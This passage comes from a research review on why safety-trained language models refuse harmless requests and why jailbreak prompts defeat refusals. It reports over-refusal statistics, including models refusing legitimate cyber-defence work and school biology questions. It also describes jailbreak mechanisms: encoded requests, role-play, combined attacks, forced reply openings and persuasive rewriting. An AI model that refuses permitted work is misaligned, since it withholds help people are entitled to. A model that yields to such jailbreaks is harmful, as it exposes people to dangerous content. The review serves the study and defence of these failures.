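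GPT-4o also reworded each trigger three times, moving further from the original each time. The model refused 71% of the close paraphrases, 64% of the looser ones and 45% of the loosest. So the more a harmless request resembles a harmful training example, the more likely the model is to refuse it. But before training, the model had refused only 2% of the loosest versions, so it had also become much more cautious in general.

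If triggers cause over-refusal, helpful answers to those same triggers should reduce it. Xue and colleagues therefore compared two sets of harmless examples to mix into the safety training: about 22,000 general questions from a public dataset called Alpaca, and just 248 examples made from the triggers. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
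|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (hard OR-Bench prompts) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

Training on the matched examples worked far better with about 1% of the data, but made the model slightly less safe. However, the comparison model behaved strangely. After training on 22,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers, it refused 96% of school maths problems, which have almost nothing in common with harmful requests. Refusal triggers can't easily explain that. Perhaps the training gave refusals so much weight that general examples could not balance them.

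A second comparison is better evidence that closeness matters, because it kept the source of the harmless examples the same and changed only how close they were to the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues made the harmless examples from the looser rewordings instead of the triggers themselves, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%.

The remedy also reduced refusals of harmless prompts when the researchers replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, using a reward from a rule that checks whether a response is harmful. The model refused 67% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, with general examples and 18% with matched ones. But with matched examples it also answered 25% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 8%.

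Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces refusals to below the level before safety training, but in their figures, the imitation-trained Llama 3 model refuses more often than it did before safety training on every harmless test. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a refusal in unusual words would count as an answer.

### Refusing the defenders

Cybersecurity is a natural place to look for learned cues outside the laboratory, because people who defend computer systems use the same vocabulary as people who attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the three models in the study, all from 2024, refused 291 of them,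 or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Students wrote the requests during a competition, and those who used attack words may well have asked for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning.

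The listed words also explain fewer refusals than the ratio suggests. The published rates average out to 12.2% only if about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of these words. Those requests account for roughly 36 refusals, or one in eight of all refusals.

Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the attack words and any claim of authorization ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, did so 83% of the time. The models therefore seem to react to something broader than particular words. The researchers suggest that they react to how close a request is to harmful content, which would fit the refusal-trigger study, but they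 did not measure how close these requests were to any harmful training data.

The models most often refused requests for some of the most useful defensive work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in a computer's configuration) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused no requests about reading logs.

Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the work was authorized, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. The claim may not have caused the extra refusals, since students may have mentioned authorization mainly when a request looked suspicious. To check, the researchers rewrote the requests without the claim, and refusals fell to 13.7%.

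This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published rates imply about 130 such requests, and the fall amounts to roughly ten refusals. The paper also describes rewriting requests that the models had refused, and Larsen's resampling showed that some refused requests get an answer when they are sent again unchanged. A fair test would also have resent the original wording. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate when attack words and authorization appeared together, seems to rest on only about ten requests.

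In the Tech Against Terrorism test, by contrast, models gave far more usable help to people who said they were safety researchers than to people who said they were terrorists. The two results are compatible, because models can help people who claim good intent more than those who admit bad intent, but less than those who state no intent.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that had already happened, but that this effect disappeared when the request also included attack words or a claim of authorization.

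Campbell and colleagues probably overestimated the overall refusal rate. They detected refusals by matching phrases, including warnings that something "could be misused", which can also appear in helpful answers. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, compared with 50% by phrase matching. Phrase matching could also exaggerate the effect of attack words, because answers about attacks contain more warnings.

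### How one example changes the answer to another

A model learns cues for refusal from its training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tried to explain how this could happen even when that data also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with correct, helpful answers.

For each training example, the training software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers with one entry for every adjustable parameter in the model. The gradient points in the direction of parameter change that would most quickly make the example's target response less probable, so a training step changes the parameters in the opposite direction. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, a training step on one also makes the other's target response more probable.

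In October 2026 Chen and colleagues reported Llama 2 7B's gradients for harmful prompts, plainly harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that sound risky. The gradients for the harmful prompts were very similar to one another and lay mostly along a few shared directions. The researchers attribute this to refusals being so repetitive. The gradients for the harmless prompts varied much more, because each helpful answer is different.

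Researchers calculated two gradients for each harmless prompt that sounds risky, one with the correct helpful answer as the target and one with a refusal. The gradients for harmful examples were more similar to the refusal's gradient than to the helpful answer's gradient. Training the model to refuse a dangerous request should therefore also make it more likely to refuse a harmless request that sounds similar, even though no training example shows it refusing the harmless request.

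Chen and colleagues measure that inclination with the refusal preference margin,

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x).$$

It is the natural log of how many times as probable a particular refusal is as a particular helpful answer to the same prompt. At zero, the two are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the refusal over the answer by about 2.7.

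A small training step raises the margin if the harmful examples' gradient overlaps more with the refusal's gradient than with the helpful answer's gradient. The change is roughly the step size times the difference between these two overlaps. Chen and colleagues prove that the margin rises whenever the contribution from the few shared directions is positive and outweighs the contribution from the remaining directions.

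Small updates from harmful training examples can add up to a large increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer a harmless prompt, and it starts by refusing 20% of the time. If each of 200 harmful examples raises the margin (the log-odds of refusal) by 0.01, the margin rises by 2 in total. This multiplies the odds of refusal by about 7.4, so the model ends up refusing 65% of the time.

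The trained model's margin minus the reference model's margin equals the implicit reward for refusing minus the implicit reward for answering. In the example, training on dangerous requests made the implicit reward for refusing a harmless request 2 higher than that for answering it. An outsider who computed this difference would find a misspecified reward, even though no developer or labeller had preferred that refusal.

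The proof covers only the training steps that come from harmful examples. A real training run also includes steps from harmless lookalikes, which lower the margin again, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two. Chen and colleagues think the proof's condition usually holds because harmful gradients lie largely within the shared directions, which makes the remaining contribution small. But the shared part must also favour refusal, and the main evidence that it does is average similarities in one model.

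### Correcting the updates

Giving harmful examples less weight could reduce needless refusals, but it might also make the model worse at refusing dangerous requests, so Chen and colleagues changed the updates from the harmless lookalikes. They found the ten directions that best summarise the harmful examples' gradients and removed the part of each lookalike's gradient that lies along them. The model then learns to answer the lookalike using only directions that have little to do with refusing.

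The GOAL method has a second component that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless prompts that resemble them. This component was motivated by plots of Llama 2 7B's representations, in which the two kinds of prompt were separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in later layers. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in a representation, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model can no longer distinguish the prompts.

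The researchers trained three models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 lookalikes. They compared GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model answered, on the hard OR-Bench prompts and on CoCoNot, a benchmark whose prompts were not part of the training data:

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
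|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, OR-Bench | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B, OR-Bench | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B, OR-Bench | 20% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemma 7B, CoCoNot | 77% | 81% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B, CoCoNot | 72% | 88% | 90% |
| Llama 2 13B, CoCoNot | 68% | 85% | 89% |

After training with GOAL, the models scored 96 or 97% for safety on JailbreakBench, at least as high as before. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

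For the Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. It raised Llama 2 7B's score on OR-Bench by 40 points, and GOAL added another 11. Training on a hundred lookalikes with the right answers was evidently enough to overcome much of the tendency to refuse. But ordinary fine-tuning made Gemma refuse slightly more of the OR-Bench prompts, while GOAL made it refuse fewer.

The gradient correction accounts for only part of GOAL's advantage. Without the second component, Llama 2 7B answered 72% of the OR-Bench prompts, 6 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning. The correction also doesn't change the harmful examples' own pull, so its success doesn't directly confirm that this pull causes over-refusal. Researchers could test that by removing the pull and checking whether over-refusal disappears. The experiments also covered only three small models from 2023 and early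 2024, and used only imitation training.

### The sentence at the start of a refusal

If refusals produce similar updates because they use the same words, changing the words should reduce over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. It splits the refusals in a safety dataset into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request.

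They then trained pretrained models that had not yet had any instruction tuning, using 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The harmful prompts were the same every time, and only the form of the response changed. The table shows how often two of the models answered the harmless prompts in XSTest, and how often they complied with the harmful ones in a benchmark called MaliciousInstruct:

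| Form of the refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Without the refusal statement, Llama answered 71% of the harmless prompts instead of 39%. It did even better when the rationale named the specific thing the user had asked for, such as counterfeiting money, instead of calling it "this kind of behavior". Kim and Kim controlled the responses and kept the prompts the same, so this is good evidence that the wording of a refusal affects how far refusals spread. They also report that the difference remained when they controlled for response length, which Rao and colleagues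 had found could mislead in a different experiment.

The improvement came with some loss of safety. Kim and Kim describe this loss as rare, but Mistral went from answering none of the harmful prompts in this benchmark to answering 6 to 8% of them. On four collections of jailbreak-style prompts, however, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on full refusals. Average harmful compliance was 20% with rationales alone and 21% with full refusals for Llama, and 15% and 16% for Mistral.

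Kim and Kim also put a neutral sentence, "Thank you for asking!", in front of every rationale. Llama then answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, almost as few as with a real refusal statement. When they used 15 different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55%. Much of the unnecessary refusal therefore seems to come from always using the same opening. A model that writes one token at a time can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a prompt looks roughly like a safety example, and the rest of its response then follows from that opening.

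This fits Chen and colleagues' account, since starting every refusal with the same words would make the updates from harmful examples more alike. But neither study tested whether it does, because Kim and Kim didn't measure gradients and Chen and colleagues didn't vary the refusals' wording.

Kim and Kim also tested whether the model learns to associate the statement with particular words. They added it only to training examples that contained one chosen word, such as "shoot", and left the rest as rationales. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%. For "kill", the rate fell only from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of 50. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to one of the other four words instead, so most of that drop had nothing to do with the word "money".

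These models learned to refuse by imitation, before reward training. Reward training can correct refusals of harmless requests, but under the odds formula, the more often the reference model refuses such a request, the more the reward for answering it must exceed the reward for refusing.

### A filter that blocks on purpose

In July 2026, users of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, complained that it would not answer school-level biology questions. NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts showing it declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or to list open questions in cancer research. These individual screenshots don't show how often the model refused such questions. But Anthropic confirmed the general problem when it notified users that "the safeguards are intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work.

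Harmless requests can be blocked even when the reward has no fault. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Separate classifiers check each request, and when one flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it preferred a crude filter to delaying the release by weeks or months.

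Anthropic also chose to block some requests that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Suppose, in a higher-stakes version of the earlier lethal dose example, that answering one malicious request does 100,000 times as much damage as blocking one harmless request. Blocking a whole type of question is then worthwhile if more than about one in 100,000 of the people asking it are malicious, even if nearly everyone blocked is harmless. The threshold is lower if another model answers the blocked question, because a mistaken block then does the user less harm.

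The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the decision on similar grounds. It assumes that about 5% of ordinary requests go to the weaker model, and points out that without the filter users would not have had Fable 5 at all, so the weaker model would have handled all their requests. It also mentions that Fable 5 could not answer questions about its own system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks.

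In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new data generated from them. The number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday health and classroom questions benefited most, while virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card. Fable 5.2 followed in November, with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before.

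To calculate an over-refusal rate, an outsider would need to know how many harmless requests people sent and how many of those the filter stopped, not just how far blocks fell. Anthropic also counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to catch that kind of request. By that definition, a blocked question about butterflies might not have been a false positive in July, when the company meant to block nearly all biology.

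### How often the models themselves over-refuse

Anthropic's system cards suggest that its recent models, unlike the filter, seldom refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model refused 0.06% of harmless test requests, or about one in 1,700, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes Fable 5's over-refusal rates as very low on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias.

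Mythos Preview refused few harmless requests, but it also handled requests that broke Anthropic's rules less reliably. It responded safely to 97.84% of them, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that gap came from requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, where it failed more than a quarter of the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more harmless ones.

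These are the developer's own tests, and the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19.5% refusal rate in the cyber-defence competition shows how high the rate can be where harmless work resembles an attack, but it can't be compared with the 0.06% for a much newer model on different requests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company now recommends measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal. A model that turned away every user who mentioned suicide would score well on refusal rate alone, but Anthropic considers that behaviour a failure in itself.

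### Telling a block from a refusal

With Fable 5, an observer can usually tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model's training. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. If Fable 5 declines in its own words, without a notice or a switch, the refusal most likely comes from its training.

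Developers who connect their own software to the model can more easily distinguish a block by the safety classifiers from the model's own refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that a request declined by the classifiers returns as a successful response with a field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A refusal that the model writes itself should arrive as ordinary text. Researchers who detect refusals by matching set phrases in the response, as Xue and colleagues and Campbell and colleagues did, could therefore mistake an empty blocked response for compliance. If they have set up automatic switching to another model, they could instead score that model's answer, which may be a refusal caused by its own training.

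A cleaner test is to send the same request to the same model without the filter. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's classifiers, so this test is possible in principle. If Mythos 5 answers a question that Fable 5 blocks, the filter is responsible. However, only approved users have access to Mythos 5, and they would need to repeat each question several times because either model may itself answer a question once and refuse it the next time.

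Repeating a question is a less informative test of a model's consistency when the rest of the conversation changes. Fable 5's classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's latest message, so the same question can be allowed in one conversation and blocked in another because of something the user never typed. A blocked message that stays in the conversation can also trigger the classifiers again after the user switches back to Fable 5. Both cases would look like inconsistency in the model to someone who sees only the questions and replies.

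## Why can a jailbreak prompt turn a refusal into an answer?

A model that refuses a plain request may answer a disguised version of it because the new wording makes the answer more probable. The model could already produce that answer after pretraining. Researchers disagree about why the refusal fails. Some focus on what the training rewarded or which prompts it covered, others on which part of the reply training changed or how the model represents harm internally.

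### Two gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways. They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt can be written so that the model could refuse only by ignoring a harmless instruction or by continuing the text in a way that almost never occurs in pretraining data.

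A second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to process a request written in a form that appears in none of its refusal examples. It then responds as it would to any other request.

The odds formula for the best possible policy shows how competing objectives can produce a jailbreak even when the reward is sound. In the earlier example, training raised refusals of the plainly worded request from 20% to 93%. Now suppose a different wording makes a refusal so unnatural that the reference model refuses only 0.1% of the time. With the same reward gap and the same $\beta$ of 0.5, the trained model refuses about 5% of the time. The reward ranks the refusal first under both wordings, so this jailbreak does not depend on the reward errors to which Xie and colleagues attribute jailbreaks.

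The formula does not account for mismatched generalisation because it gives the best policy for every possible prompt, whereas real training covers only some prompts. On the rest, the model's behaviour depends on how closely its internal representation of the prompt resembles those of prompts it was trained to refuse.

If competing objectives cause a jailbreak, removing the conflict while leaving the rest of the prompt mostly unchanged should make the model refuse again. If mismatched generalisation causes it, a model that understands more forms of input should be vulnerable to more attacks.

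Wei and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. They ran the models at temperature 0 and labelled the replies by hand. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none. With one attack based on competing objectives, GPT-4 answered 7, but it answered only 2 when the conflict was removed. Removing the conflict from another such attack reduced the count from 8 to 0. With so few requests, the drop from 7 to 2 could be chance, but the drop from 8 to 0 is hard to explain that way.

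To study mismatched generalisation, the researchers compared how two models handled requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, and 91% of its replies were too confused to count as either a refusal or an answer. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered 34% and refused the other 66%. Its safety training therefore carried over to the encoded text, but less reliably than its ability to read it.

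Combinations of simple attacks worked best. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against GPT-4 and at least one against Claude. Of a further 317 requests that both models refused when asked plainly, the three strongest attacks were enough to make GPT-4 answer 96% and Claude 99%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that models can resist individual techniques but fail when an attacker combines them.

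Claude v1.3 refused every request inside a role-play prompt, even a harmless control request, probably because Anthropic had trained it against such prompts. This training had apparently taught the model to refuse the role-play format itself, much as Xue and colleagues' models learned to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests.

### Why a larger model is not enough

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone would not remove either weakness. They trace competing objectives to what the model is trained to optimise, so a bigger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict. They cite InstructGPT, whose objective included the drift penalty and a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Both terms pull the model towards its earlier behaviour while it learns to refuse.

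In the toy example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would return the refusal rate for the unnatural wording to almost 100%, but the weaker drift penalty would also make it easier for the policy to exploit the reward's mistakes. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require developers to build human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards.

Wei and colleagues suggest that scale could make mismatched generalisation worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. Their main evidence is the comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on encoded text. In the same study, however, two popular role-play prompts worked less often on GPT-4, at 75% and 50% of requests, than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where each worked on 97%. The two models also differed in more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could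 confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were closed.

An external filter can't block an encoded request that it can't decode, so Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", in which safeguards are as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Tests from 2026 are consistent with the claim that something other than capability determines how well a system resists jailbreaks. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), compares four leading commercial models by the number of "universal" attacks found, meaning attacks that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. Using only techniques that were already public, the testers found 448 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts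 reflect each model and its filters together. The weakness is still widespread, since MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested 39 models and all did worse under jailbreak prompts than in ordinary safety tests.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Wei and colleagues' two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis, but describes the reasons for these failures as not well enough understood. This is partly because the categories are so broad that almost any successful jailbreak fits one of them after the fact, since the prompt either conflicts with the safety training or lies outside it. Later work has therefore looked for more specific faults inside the model.

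### Safety in the first few words

One such fault is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, a pattern Qi and colleagues called shallow alignment in 2024. If a model's first words are an apology, the rest of the refusal follows naturally. If something makes the reply begin as an answer, the model continues it much as it would have before safety training.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tried to explain why training has this effect. They measured how far Llama 3.1 8B's next-token probabilities had moved from those of its pretrained version at each position in replies to harmful requests. This difference, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, was about 1.8 at the start of a reply and fell to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

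The training loss for a response is a sum over its tokens,

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Every position has its own term, but Bach and colleagues argue that early positions have more influence on the model's parameters, for two reasons. Early tokens depend on less preceding text, so their training signal passes through fewer intermediate calculations. They also form part of the context for every later token, so several terms of the loss affect the parameters that shape them, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

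This mechanism is plausible, but the paper's figures don't demonstrate it, because they show probabilities at each position rather than the strength of the training signal. A simpler explanation would predict the same pattern. When a model already gives the correct token a probability of $p$, training pushes up that token's score with a strength proportional to $1-p$. Suppose that before safety training, the first word of an apology has a probability of 5% and each later word has a probability of 95% given the words before it. The first word then gets a push 19 times as strong as each later word. Ordinary safety examples are also refusals from beginning to end, so the model gets no practice at refusing after it has started to answer. In Kim and Kim's experiment, a fixed opening sentence caused much of the over-refusal, which suggests that the first words matter for harmless requests too.

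To find where learning is incomplete, Bach and colleagues introduced an indicator they call base-favoured tokens. At position $t$ these are

$$B_t = \{v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\},$$

the tokens $v$ that the pretrained model considers more probable than the safety-trained model does. In the first few positions, they counted about 45 such tokens for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones. From the fifteenth position on, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that instruction tuning changes a model's style along with its willingness to answer.

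The indicator has three problems as a sign of incomplete learning. First, token probabilities add up to one, so training that makes some tokens more probable must make others less probable, and base-favoured tokens will exist however complete the learning is. Second, these tokens were most common at the start of replies, where safety training had changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the early ones to competition between old and new preferences, and only the later ones to a weak signal. Third, the analysis compares the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

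An intervention on Llama 3.1 8B gives stronger evidence. While the model generated a reply, the researchers lowered the score of each token that the pretrained model favoured more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the difference between the two. Attacks that force the start of a reply then succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 47.5%. Scores on most ordinary benchmarks changed by little more than a point, although the score on ToxiGen fell by almost five. In terms of the implicit reward, this procedure exaggerates the change that instruction tuning made to each token's score. The result therefore shows that the tuned model still differs from the pretrained one in a useful direction late in a reply, but that the difference is normally too small to stop an answer that has already begun.

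Running two models at once is expensive, so Bach and colleagues built the same idea into training. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and, at each point in an answer, found the 100 tokens that the pretrained model favoured most relative to the safety-trained one. A penalty then pushed those tokens' scores towards zero. At the same time, the model learned to imitate a teacher whose scores were 1.2 times those of the safety-trained model minus 0.2 times those of the pretrained one. These are the success rates of attacks that force the start of a reply:

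| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points. The remedy helped every model, but attacks on Qwen 2.5 still succeeded in 44% of cases. An earlier remedy from Qi and colleagues did almost as well on Llama 2, the only model on which the paper compares the two, with an attack success rate of 0.8%. That method trains models on replies that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse, so it should work if the main problem is too little training on such replies.

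Bach and colleagues also found that, before the remedy, 145 of Qwen 3's 384 replies discussed safety explicitly, and 136 of those 145 were still harmful. Most of the safety discussion came after the harmful content, but these replies show that a model can produce both a warning and the content it warns about in the same reply.

### Registering harm and answering anyway

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak prompt could suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

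They looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it reads a prompt. Chat software adds a few markers after the user's last word to show that the user's turn is over. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden state at the user's last word with the one at the last marker. At each position they calculated

$$\cos(h, \mu_1) - \cos(h, \mu_2),$$

averaged over the model's layers. Here $h$ is the hidden state for a prompt, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average hidden states of two groups of prompts, and the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. At the user's last word the groups are harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a harm score. At the last marker the groups are refused and answered prompts, which gives a refusal score.

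The two scores usually agreed, but they disagreed where the model had made a mistake. Harmful requests that a model had answered still tended to look harmful at the user's last word, and looked like answered requests only at the last marker. Harmless requests that it had refused had a low harm score and a high refusal score. So a model can refuse a harmless request without misjudging it as harmful.

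These patterns are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the hidden states directly. Adding the difference between the harmful and harmless averages made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but had a much weaker effect on the other two models. Adding the difference between the refused and answered averages made Llama 3 refuse up to 100% of harmless requests.

A second experiment separated harm from refusal more clearly. The researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Shifting the hidden states along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction left it at "No". If the harm direction merely encouraged refusal, it would also have favoured "No", so it seems to affect the model's judgement of the request.

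Zhao and colleagues then turned the harm score into a detector, which labels a request harmful if the score is above zero. Its accuracy on successful attacks therefore shows how often the model still registered harm while answering:

| What got the harmful request answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated text added to it | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| An elaborate template around it | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
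| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Nothing (the model answered the plain request) | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Machine-generated text almost never changed the harm score's classification of a request, so it must have acted on the step from detecting harm to refusing. Persuasive rewriting changed the classification in 25 to 58% of cases. In those cases the model seems to have misclassified the request as harmless, although the score could also have fallen because persuasive texts differ in length and style from the plain requests used to compute the averages. The last row suggests that Llama 3 and Qwen 2 answered many plain harmful requests because they failed to detect the harm.

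Separate representations would help with defence, because a detector could read the harm score even when the reply gives no warning. On Qwen 2, such a detector caught 75.0% of the persuasive attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, an external filter from Meta. Llama Guard did better on template attacks, catching 91.4% compared with the detector's 53.5%.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests and found that its harm scores hardly changed, which is consistent with the model representing harm and refusal separately. But they report a similar result for the refusal representation. If the model began to comply while neither score changed much, something else must also influence whether it complies. The three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and outsiders can't run this analysis on commercial models.

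### Do all jailbreaks exploit the same weakness?

The differences between the rows of that table suggest that jailbreaks work in more than one way. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their total of 10,800 attempts presumably includes the 300 original requests with no attack applied.

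For each model, they trained probes, small classifiers that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed. The data had equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. On attack methods included in their training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Whether a jailbreak will work can therefore often be predicted before the model starts to answer.

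The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out method was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. They transferred better only for Mistral's Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different kinds of jailbreak depend on different internal features. If every jailbreak suppressed the same refusal signal in the same way, a probe that had found that signal should also have worked on new methods.

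The probes may also have simply learned to tell the jailbreak methods apart. Some methods in the study hardly ever worked, while one succeeded against Ministral more than 90% of the time. Suppose that one method works 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that identified only the method would predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time, but it would be useless on a method that wasn't in its training data.

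Kirch and colleagues partly answered this objection by using the probes to alter hidden states while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests, which contained no attack method for the probes to detect. Shifting the hidden states towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and shifting them the other way reduced it about as much as additional safety training did. Probes that can learn curved boundaries had larger and more reliable effects than those limited to a single direction. The probes evidently relied partly on features that affect compliance, even if some of their accuracy came from detecting the attack method.

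Zhao and colleagues' results suggest what some of those features might be. Kirch and colleagues probed the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal and little about harm. A probe there may detect whether the model is about to refuse without showing how a jailbreak prevents refusal. The poor transfer matters more to developers in practice, because a detector that does well on known jailbreaks may offer little protection against new kinds.

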